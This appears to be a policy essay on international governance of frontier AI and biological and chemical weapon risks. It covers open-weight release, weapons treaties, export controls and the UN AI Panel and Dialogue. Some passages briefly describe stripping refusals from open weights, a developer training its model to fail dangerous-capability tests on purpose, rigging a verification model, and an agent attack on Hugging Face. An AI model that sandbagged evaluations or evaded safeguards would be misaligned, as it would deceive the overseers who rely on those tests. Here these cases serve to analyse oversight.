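| Customer checks | Usually light | Thorough | None once copies circulate |
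| Repair or withdrawal after a failure | Yes | Yes | Not for existing copies |
| Protection against theft | Yes | Yes, if the provider keeps the weights | No longer relevant |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Yes | Might defeat the purpose | Yes, though further training can restore some ability |

The safeguards that Anthropic planned in 2024 combined several of these. A classifier, a separate model, scores an answer for danger as the main model produces it and can interrupt. Slower checks go over conversations afterwards. If a user finds a way round the safeguards, the company can retrain the classifier for everyone. For vetted laboratories, the company would adjust the safeguards according to the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its work, so a vaccine researcher could get answers that the public could not. The remaining dangers would be a disloyal employee or a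 stolen account, and somebody would have to decide which countries' laboratories qualify.

When a model's weights are open, most of the safeguards in the table work only if the user leaves them in place. A model that passes an evaluation with closed weights could fail once the weights are released. Evaluators should test an open-weight model after trying to remove its refusals and retrain it, since users will be able to do the same.

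A neutrally worded rule would therefore have very unequal effects. If every model above the threshold must have monitoring and customer checks, a company with a closed model can comply by paying for software and staff, but a company that publishes weights has to stop publishing them. The strongest American models are mostly closed, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have won users abroad with open ones. Beijing could therefore see the rule as an American commercial advantage presented as a safety measure. Open models also have support outside China. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 encouraged them, and the EU's AI Act exempts them from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

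Countries without a frontier developer are mainly concerned about depending on foreign providers. Washington's export controls on Anthropic's systems showed that a provider's government can limit who uses a closed model. But nobody can take back weights that a ministry or university has already downloaded. Such a country values that permanence, even though it alarms security officials, so better evidence about pathogens may not be enough to change its position. It might also want guaranteed access.

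Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to cover both open and closed models. The weakest-link argument supports a common threshold, but OpenAI may also benefit commercially from one because it sells closed models that compete with free ones.

One possible compromise is to delay publication. A developer whose model crossed the threshold could first give it to vetted laboratories in all the participating countries, and publish the weights only after defenders had used it to prepare. Countries that mainly want eventual access would have to wait some months longer, but the delay would do more harm to companies that attract users by publishing the newest open model. For some abilities, no delay might be long enough for defenders to prepare.

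### Agreeing on results without sharing the questions

In Seoul, the ministers planned to share "evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and the words "as appropriate" matter most for weapons. A good test question about making a virus points to a step at which people fail, and the marking scheme contains the solution. The questions also show what a government's weapons specialists know and worry about. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

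Sharing test questions can also make the results unreliable. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. Under an agreement that restricts high scorers, the greater danger is that a developer who knows the questions could train its model to get exactly those wrong. Even friendly governments therefore have a reason to keep some questions from companies, and perhaps from each other.

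They could share the method instead. Two institutes might agree on the subjects, the question writers' qualifications, how to mark the answers and which human experts to compare the model with, and then each write a secret set of questions. If a model gets about half the answers right on two different sets of 200 questions, chance alone can put the scores as much as ten percentage points apart. An agreement would therefore need longer tests or a margin of that size around the pass mark. It would also need a procedure for larger gaps. For example, a few experts whom both governments trust might examine some of the disputed questions together.

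Harmless material can help build that trust. Both institutes could first test the same model on a shared set of ordinary biology questions, or observe the same laboratory task with a safe virus. If their results agreed, each would have some reason to believe the other's score on its secret questions, though an institute could still lie about dangerous questions. Before testing, each could also publish a digital fingerprint of its secret questions, a short code that doesn't reveal them but would no longer match if anyone changed them after seeing the score.

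Open-weight models are easier for another government to examine. A foreign institute can download one and test it on its own machines without the developer seeing its questions. Closed models are easier to safeguard, but to test one, the institute must either send its questions through the company's servers or persuade the company to hand over the weights.

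## Whether existing weapons treaties already cover AI models

Nearly every government has promised not to make biological or chemical weapons or help others make them. If those promises also apply to companies that deploy AI models, governments mainly need to enforce them; otherwise, a new agreement would have to fill the gap. A useful test case is a company that means no harm but publishes the weights of a model that gives real help with a pathogen, without knowing who will download them.

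### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, they agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a little anthrax. It also already covers any new virus that an AI model designs, if someone makes that virus as a weapon. The parties have confirmed at their review conferences that Article I applies to artificial biological agents and to new science.

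An AI model, however, is not a germ or a toxin. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use" such agents for hostile purposes, but governments have disagreed about the word "designed". Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself what the phrase covers, and the United States objected. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that in the American view, an item must have no other possible use, or its makers must have intended it to be capable of the hostile one. The overview adds that few items would qualify. A general-purpose model has many other uses, so it could qualify only if its developer had meant it for weapons work. Even then, the phrase covers equipment for using germs, and a model mostly helps people make them.

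Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids the parties to transfer banned items to "any recipient whatsoever" or to assist "any State, group of States or international organizations" in making them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs uses "anyone" in its summary, which is broader than the treaty's wording on assistance. That wording does not mention non-state groups, but review conferences have partly closed the gap by agreeing that the article covers recipients below the level of the state, such as terrorist groups. Article III binds governments rather than companies, so it would apply to a ministry that ran a chatbot for a foreign weapons programme, but not directly to a private developer.

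Article IV is the main source of governments' duties regarding private developers. It requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory. The article doesn't list the measures, so one government might license models while another relies on a criminal statute. American criminal law covers people who "knowingly" develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, and the company in the example does neither.

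Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives the parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A country without a frontier AI developer could cite it if its biologists lost access to a model on a foreign government's orders.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The treaty's lists of chemicals determine what companies must declare and what inspectors visit, not what is banned. A new nerve agent proposed by an AI model would therefore become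 a banned weapon as soon as someone made it for an attack, even if it was not on any list.

The CWC comes closer than any other weapons treaty to covering AI developers. Its clause on assistance is broader than the BWC's, since parties must never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. Article VII requires each government to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to punish them if they do it. Together, these clauses require governments to forbid companies to help anyone, in any way, to make a chemical weapon.

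Assistance is difficult to define. If someone could be guilty of it without knowing the other person's plans, people who write chemistry textbooks or sell laboratory glassware would be guilty too. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention applies only to people who act "knowingly". An AI developer knows that a few of its millions of users may have bad intentions, but it rarely knows which ones, and a court might not treat this general awareness as knowledge of a particular crime.

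A knowledge requirement can also reward ignorance. A company that monitors its closed model may discover that a customer is working on a nerve agent, and if it keeps serving that customer, it is knowingly helping. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up more control, but it is less likely to be liable because it will rarely learn of such work.

### Terrorists and radioactive material

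In April 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those outside the two conventions. States must have laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or assisting in doing so. They must also control "related materials", which the resolution defines to include technology that "could be used" to design or produce such weapons, if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it.

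The words "could be used" matter because they don't depend on anyone's intentions. If a government put the weights of certain models on its national control list, the resolution would require it to apply effective controls to them, though it doesn't require the government to list them. A committee of the Council collects reports on how states carry out the resolution, but it can't punish those that do little.

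Resolution 1540 doesn't cover radiological weapons. The closest treaty is the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which the General Assembly adopted in 2005. The convention makes it a crime to possess radioactive material with intent to kill or seriously injure people, or to do substantial damage. The parties must also take practicable steps against those who "knowingly provide technical assistance or information" for such crimes. A chatbot might supply that kind of help, but the provision covers only developers who know what the user is planning.

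No global treaty bans radiological weapons as such. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva in 1979, but the talks ended without a treaty, partly because some countries also wanted to outlaw attacks on nuclear power stations. The nuclear terrorism convention covers crimes by individuals and excludes the conduct of armed forces in wartime. An AI agreement that forbade help with "banned" CBRN weapons could therefore leave out radiological ones by accident.

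| Instrument | Whom it binds | Rule that comes closest to an AI developer | Why the developer may escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 states | Governments must "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons | The text does not specify which measures are necessary |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 states | Governments must forbid companies to assist anyone "in any way" | Assistance probably requires knowledge |
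| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Governments must control listed technology that "could be used" for weapons | Each government can leave models off its list |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | States that joined | Governments must act against those who "knowingly" give technical information | The developer seldom knows the user's plans |

### Two readings of the same words

Lawyers could read these texts broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, the duty to "prohibit and prevent" applies to every serious route to a biological weapon, so a government would be in breach if it let a company publish the weights of a model it knew gave substantial help toward making one. The review conferences lend this reading some support by insisting that the BWC keeps up with science. A 2007 International Court of Justice judgment on the duty to prevent genocide also lends some support. The court held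 that states must use all means reasonably available to them once they know, or should know, of a serious risk, but it warned that it was not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent.

On a narrow reading, governments promised to prevent the development of weapons, not to regulate every tool that might contribute to one. Scientists have published the genomes of dangerous viruses for decades, and no court has held that their governments breached the BWC by allowing it. Article X also protects exchanges of information. On this reading, a company that releases a general-purpose model is acting more like a scientific publisher than an arms dealer.

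Both readings cover the clear cases. A government that trains a model for its own germ-weapons programme breaches Article I, and a company that knowingly helps a terrorist should be guilty under any adequate national law. The readings differ over lawful but careless release. The broad reading is more convincing for governments than for companies, and it grows stronger as evidence accumulates. After the inconclusive laboratory trial of 2025, a government could honestly say that it did not know of a serious risk. That would be harder to say about a model whose developer had rated it CB-1, as Anthropic rated Mythos 5. A shared threshold would make the duty much clearer, because it would settle when a government ought to know of the risk.

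### Inspectors for chemistry, none for biology

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles its members declared, but investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any location in another member's territory, which could in principle include a data centre. No member has ever requested one, and inspectors trained in chemistry would learn little from examining servers.

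The OPCW has mostly studied AI and looked for useful tools, and it hasn't set rules for AI developers. It held a conference in Morocco in 2024 on how AI could help carry out the treaty, and its scientific advisers set up a temporary working group on AI. TASS's list of agenda items for the members' annual conference in November 2026 included the 2027 budget, elections and peaceful uses of chemistry, but not AI.

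The BWC has no inspectors, only a small support unit. A party can complain to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto an investigation there. The Soviet Union's conduct showed that a promise without inspection may be worth little. It was one of the treaty's three official keepers, and it went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many under civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause only in 1992. Western governments had learned the programme's true scale from a defector, not through the treaty.

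Negotiators spent the 1990s on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch countries that cheated and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. An AI company could raise the same two objections to inspections of its models.

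The BWC has done some good. Biological weapons never spread as widely as many experts had feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the negotiations, gives the treaty much of the credit. That is hard to prove, because the weapons' unpredictability may also have put governments off. Still, no government openly claims a right to biological weapons.

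### The talks in Geneva

In 2022 the parties to the BWC set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including on verification. The group, which decides by consensus, meant to finish in December 2025 but did not. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post on The Trench by an observer with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, reports that the parties' annual meeting that month lasted a single day because Russia blocked the agenda. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Russia described the group's discussion as only a "first reading" of the text. The group's Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, rejected that description.

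By the end of August's session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft at least informally. This overstates their progress, because the hardest points were still open and even agreed paragraphs lapse if the whole text fails. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the objectors in recent sessions, but in August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification and wanted to delete a reference to biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin.

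The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report goes to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was hopeful but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". "Science evolves at the speed of light, while diplomats move very slowly," Meyer said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*. After 2027, the next review conference is not due until 2032, by which time developers will have replaced today's models many times over.

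If the parties agree on the draft in December, it would set up another working group to develop verification measures, but it would not create inspections. The draft would also create a scientific advisory body, which may matter more for AI. Meyer opened the August session by pointing to viruses that researchers had designed with AI. The body's annual reports to the parties could give 189 governments a common account of what models can do in biology, so they would not have to wait for a review conference.

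### AI as an inspector

In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the parties to use the political opening rather than dwell on the details.

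The White House published no plan, according to The Trench, and the American delegation submitted no working paper in December. It instead held a lunchtime event, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in the BWC's voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. The president's speech also did not signal general support for international oversight. The day after the speech, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

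Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report every year on matters including their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. An AI model could translate these reports, compare them with scientific papers and trade records, and find discrepancies that a small office would miss. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* concludes that AI can't create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to, but could build trust by helping them collect and compare information.

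Suppose the world had 10,000 biology laboratories, 5 of which secretly worked on weapons, and an AI model flagged 90% of the guilty laboratories and 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 4 or 5 guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, so more than 95% of its accusations would be false. Somebody would have to visit the flagged laboratories to find out which were guilty, but the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to do so. The treaty's parties would also have to agree on whose model to use, because a developer could make its model overlook a friendly country's laboratories.

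### A ban on AI-developed biological weapons

Taken literally, the ban that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council in September 2026 would add very little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 already requires every state to outlaw such work by terrorists. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the former Pentagon official Andrew Weber says that Russia, China and North Korea still develop these weapons. All three are parties to the convention and deny his claim. If he is right, they are already violating the convention and would probably violate a new ban too.

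A new ban could do some harm by implying that the old one never covered AI. Negotiators could avoid this by "reaffirming" the existing rule. The parties to the BWC did something similar in 1996, when they agreed that it forbids the use of biological weapons, although Article I doesn't mention use.

A ban would also not make weapons work easier to recognise. NTI observes in *Trump-Xi Summit* that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. In one of the cases Anthropic disclosed, Claude gave a user information because the research was explicitly about attenuation, which means weakening a germ, as vaccine developers do. Anthropic had to judge intent partly from the user's country, institution and attempts to hide their location. Under a treaty that forbade only hostile purposes, governments would also have to guess at users' intent.

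The strongest argument for Amodei's proposal is that it could turn a vague duty into specific ones. BWC parties must already "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons, and a useful agreement would specify what this means for AI. For instance, it could oblige governments to make developers test for dangerous biological abilities, adopt safeguards before release and report suspected weapons work. It could also oblige a government that receives such a report to warn other countries at risk. The company in the example would then have duties before it published anything, regardless of what it knew about its users. Amodei's other proposals to the Council, on common testing standards and notice of serious incidents, would provide some of these specific duties.

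James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, thinks calls for such an agreement are "disconnected from reality". In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argues that the rivals don't yet see the same threat and that each extra participant makes agreement harder, so the UN is the wrong place to start. He also warns that China might negotiate to slow American progress. He recalls that in conventional arms talks, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

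These are serious objections to new limits on models, but they are weaker against a restated ban, because 189 states have already accepted its substance and it would favour nobody. Lewis also plays down the danger, arguing that biological weapons are hard to use and have rarely been used. But anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and one contagious virus could do far more damage than all previous terrorist attacks. His advice to ask what the existing agreements lack is sound, and it fits the better version of Amodei's proposal.

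The 2027 review conference could adopt such a text as an agreed understanding of Article IV, without a new treaty. But adoption would require consensus, and the detailed duties are the part most likely to prevent it. A text that only restated the treaty would be much easier to adopt, so governments may be tempted to announce a ban on AI-developed biological weapons and leave out everything that would change what companies do.

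### Export controls on software and data

Governments have long used export licences to control technology with both peaceful and military uses. The Australia Group, which began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, includes about forty countries and the European Union. Its members keep common lists of chemicals, germs and equipment, and each agrees to license their export under its own laws. The group has no treaty and no inspectors, so it can change its lists far more quickly than the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention can amend that treaty.

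The lists already include some software. In 2021 the members added programs for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. The members could in principle add specialised biological design tools or the weights of models above an agreed threshold. This would also strengthen resolution 1540, which requires states to control technology on multilateral lists.

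The group's technology controls are weak on publication because they exempt information in the public domain, which includes weights that anyone can download. The United States also exempted open weights when it introduced controls on the most powerful models' weights in January 2025, and it withdrew the rule a few months later. To control open weights, members would have to restrict their initial publication, which is closer to censorship than to a customs check. Closed models pose a different problem because a foreign customer can query a model on an American server without ever receiving the weights. The government would have to control access to the service as well as the transfer of the weights.

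Data may be easier to control than models. The most dangerous datasets would link particular genetic changes to how easily a virus spreads or how severely it harms people. Few laboratories can produce such data, and much of it does not yet exist. Treaty members could agree to require a license for sharing new data of this kind without restricting ordinary biology. That would slow anyone who wanted to train or retrain an open model for such work, though it would not affect data already online.

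China and Russia do not belong to the Australia Group, so it can't supply a global consensus on its own. Many developing countries also see it as a club of rich suppliers that denies them technology they are entitled to under Article X. India once criticised such groups but joined the Australia Group in 2018. The same dispute continues in the Geneva talks, where transfer controls remained "deeply contested" in August, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Countries that refused a licence for a model could ease the dispute by offering the applicant supervised access instead, so that a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi, for example, could use the model without holding its weights.

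## What the General Assembly has agreed and where it has split

Export-control groups can act quickly partly because most countries do not belong to them, whereas every UN member sits in the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted four texts on artificial intelligence without a vote between March 2024 and August 2025. In February 2026 it had to vote on the members of its scientific panel, and in November one of its committees split 79 to 57 over a text supporting the panel. None of these decisions limits what a company may release, but they show which wording governments with opposed political systems can accept.

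### Four texts without a vote

The United States introduced the first text, resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, 2024). The early sponsors did not include China, Russia or India, but China later joined, and more than 120 states backed the text. IISD, a Canadian institute that follows sustainable development, quotes the resolution's strongest sentence, which calls on states and others "to refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights".

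An epidemic would threaten the right to life, so a government could argue that this sentence already covers a model that gives real help with a pathogen. But each state decides which risks are undue, and the sentence concerns the use of a system rather than its release. The resolution also encourages states to test AI systems and reduce their risks before deployment, but it doesn't specify a test or a result that should stop a release. In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, Munoz Tellez (2024) found that the resolution recognised some of the risks, "though not sufficiently".

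China introduced resolution 78/311, on helping countries build their own AI capacity, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024. It had American support and more than 140 sponsors. It calls for "an open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment", according to China Daily (2024). Developing countries could read this as a promise of access, and China could cite it against American trade restrictions. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role but strongly criticised its plan to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The United States could support the resolution and keep the plan because an Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation.

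In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Russia proposed an amendment against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. In the Compact, states promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. They also counted "open artificial intelligence models" among digital public goods, provided that the models follow the law and "do no harm". That condition leaves room for withholding a dangerous model's weights, but opponents of withholding them could still quote the phrase as language that every government let pass.

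Resolution 79/325 created the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the reactions. The European Union welcomed the consensus. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, warned that its "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up its priorities, such as capacity-building. The United States chose not to oppose the Panel publicly. It did not ask for a vote on AI, although at the same meeting it demanded one on UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against.

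| Text | Level of agreement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | Shared principles | Which risks are "undue", and who decides |
| Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | Shared principles, mainly about access | Which technology anyone must share |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Shared principles, and a promise to gather evidence | When an open model does harm |
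| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Institutions for producing shared evidence | What governments should do with the evidence |

All four were easier to accept because they deal with civilian AI or development and impose no binding duties. Negotiators tightened the military exclusion while drafting resolution 79/325. In one version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the resolution itself "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. In the 17 July version, negotiators extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The tighter wording would have given experts no mandate to examine military AI, which they could have done under the looser wording.

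This exclusion is awkward for biological and chemical weapons because hospitals and armies can use the same foundation model. The Panel may examine how a publicly available model could help a terrorist, but a government's secret weapons programme is outside its remit. The Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions, which Russia and North Korea have opposed. UN members have put off discussing rules for AI-based weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

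### How the Panel works

The UN Secretary-General recommends the Panel's forty members, and the General Assembly appoints them. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and elect co-chairs from developed and developing countries, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count*. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

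The General Assembly approved the appointments to the Panel by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee because of his reported links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

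The United States was therefore objecting to the UN's role, while Ukraine was objecting to one appointment. About three-fifths of the 193 member states voted to approve the Panel's members, and 72 did not vote. The states that approved them wanted different things from the Panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while Britain urged it to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

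The Panel synthesises existing research and is not allowed to recommend policies. When it presented its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommending policies would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa described the report as "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive" and thought this made it usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

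Ressa added that the prescribing would happen in Geneva the following week, when governments met for the Global Dialogue. But the Dialogue has no power to prescribe either. So the UN has separated the experts from the politicians, as Bengio wanted, but has given neither group the task of proposing a rule on deployment. A government that wants such a rule has to draft it and find supporters elsewhere in the UN system.

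The report covers seven fields, from AI science to children's safety, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Ressa said the Panel wrote it in about a month and a half and that it contains "the minimum we all agree on". Agreement among forty people from 37 countries lends weight to the report's warnings, but requiring agreement can weaken or remove a warning that only some of the experts accept. A health ministry preparing for a rare disaster, such as an engineered epidemic, may need a well-argued minority view. The procedures that Britain asked for could help if they let the Panel publish its disagreements along with its common findings.

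The Panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. It published one on AI agents as the Assembly's session opened in September 2026, describing the attack on Hugging Face about two months earlier. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that session's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Most would presumably have mentioned AI without the brief, but it gave them an account of the attack from a source other than the company whose agents had carried it out.

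### Whether shared evidence leads to shared rules

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the longest test of whether a scientific panel can get governments to agree on rules. Two UN agencies set it up in 1988, and it too informs policy without prescribing it. It published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a framework convention two years later. In 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly all governments accepted common temperature goals but left each country to choose its own emissions target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

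Governments took two years to get from shared evidence on climate change to shared principles, and about 25 to reach a treaty with temperature goals for all countries. At that pace, they would agree on a capability threshold for AI models in about 2051. Common scientific measurements and forecasts made the later climate agreements possible, but they could not settle who should bear the burden. The same question arises with AI when a rule would let one country's companies sell closed models but stop another's from publishing open ones.

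The IPCC has nevertheless influenced targets without recommending any. In Paris, governments invited it to study warming of 1.5 degrees. It reported in 2018 that staying close to that limit would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around mid-century, and many governments then adopted 2050 as their target. The AI Panel could likewise report the consequences of a choice and leave the choice to governments. For example, it could assess which tests best predict whether a model will help novices in a laboratory, or how many current models a proposed threshold would affect.

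Governments have more control over the IPCC than over the AI Panel. They are the IPCC's members and approve its summaries line by line, which takes years but makes it harder for them to disown the findings. They appoint the AI Panel's experts but do not approve what the experts write. This let the Panel publish within five months of its appointment, but a government that voted against appointing the experts can easily reject their conclusions.

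Evidence about AI is also harder to share. Scientists in any country can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models, and they may have good reasons not to publish tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. But a limit on frontier models would at first affect a few companies rather than everyone who drives a car or heats a house. If the governments of the countries where those companies are based wanted a rule, they could probably agree on one much faster than governments did on climate.

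### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technologies office:

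- AI holds great promise for sustainable development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and particularly the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
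- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the areas of convergence is devoted to frontier risk or to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, although the latter was one of the meeting's four themes. The closest wording is the mention of risks in the first area and a wish for "interoperable approaches" in the fourth. This does not prove that delegations dismissed the danger, because co-chairs seeking convergence among 163 delegations will tend to choose points that hardly anyone disputes, and many delegations would dispute a limit on powerful models.

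In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions urged the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoriums on several kinds of AI, including systems that "meaningfully enhance" CBRN threats. They based the request on the sentence about undue risks in resolution 78/265, turning a vague principle into a specific demand. None of the four areas contains such a ban. The coalitions also complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments.

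Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcome the range of countries involved and note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They mainly criticize the UN's lack of authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, even though researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms. They also regret the absence of the United States, whose policies affect the AI industry and the positions of smaller countries.

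They propose moving towards mandatory disclosure and "enforceable red lines". The Dialogue could not enforce these itself, and trying to give it that power might drive away governments that came only to talk. Aneja and Gupta's more modest proposal seems easier to carry out. They suggest that the Dialogue could help national regulators with practical tools, such as model disclosure requirements and ways to report incidents. Governments could then use these tools under their own laws without waiting for a global agreement.

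### The developing countries' case

In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI compared membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, most of them developing, had joined none, and that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all of them. The figure of seven somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that no other country could have joined. The figure of 118 does not, because several of the other initiatives had a much wider membership.

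Developing countries' claim to a say rests partly on fairness, because rules made without them could determine which models their universities may download and which services their hospitals may buy. According to UN News, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. A government without a frontier developer in its country can do little to shape frontier models through its own licensing laws, so international talks are its main chance to influence them.

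In Inter Press Service's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the UN Development Programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, argues that AI could widen inequality as climate change, trade and debt have done, but faster. Because "the rules of AI are still being written", she thinks Pacific countries should help shape them now rather than wait for others to agree on the frameworks.

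Apart from fairness, there is a practical reason to include more states in negotiations. States that had no part in writing an agreement have less reason to enforce it, and one lax country can make everyone less safe. Representation alone would not be enough, because states need trained officials and laboratories to carry out an agreement.

Many of these governments put access to AI before the risks of frontier models, which is reasonable. A country that lacks computing power and skilled staff is already missing the benefits of AI in health and farming, while the danger of AI-assisted weapons is uncertain and comes mainly from models that others build. When the Group of 77 and China accepted resolution 79/325, the group's representative spoke of public services, education, health and closing divides. Under a proposal that only restricts models, these countries would have to give up something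 they want in order to reduce a danger they did little to create.

However, developing countries may have a greater interest in safety than their speeches suggest. They would probably suffer most from an engineered epidemic, because they have fewer hospital beds and less money for vaccines, and many received Covid-19 vaccines long after rich countries did. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, also question whether more access is always desirable, and ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads.

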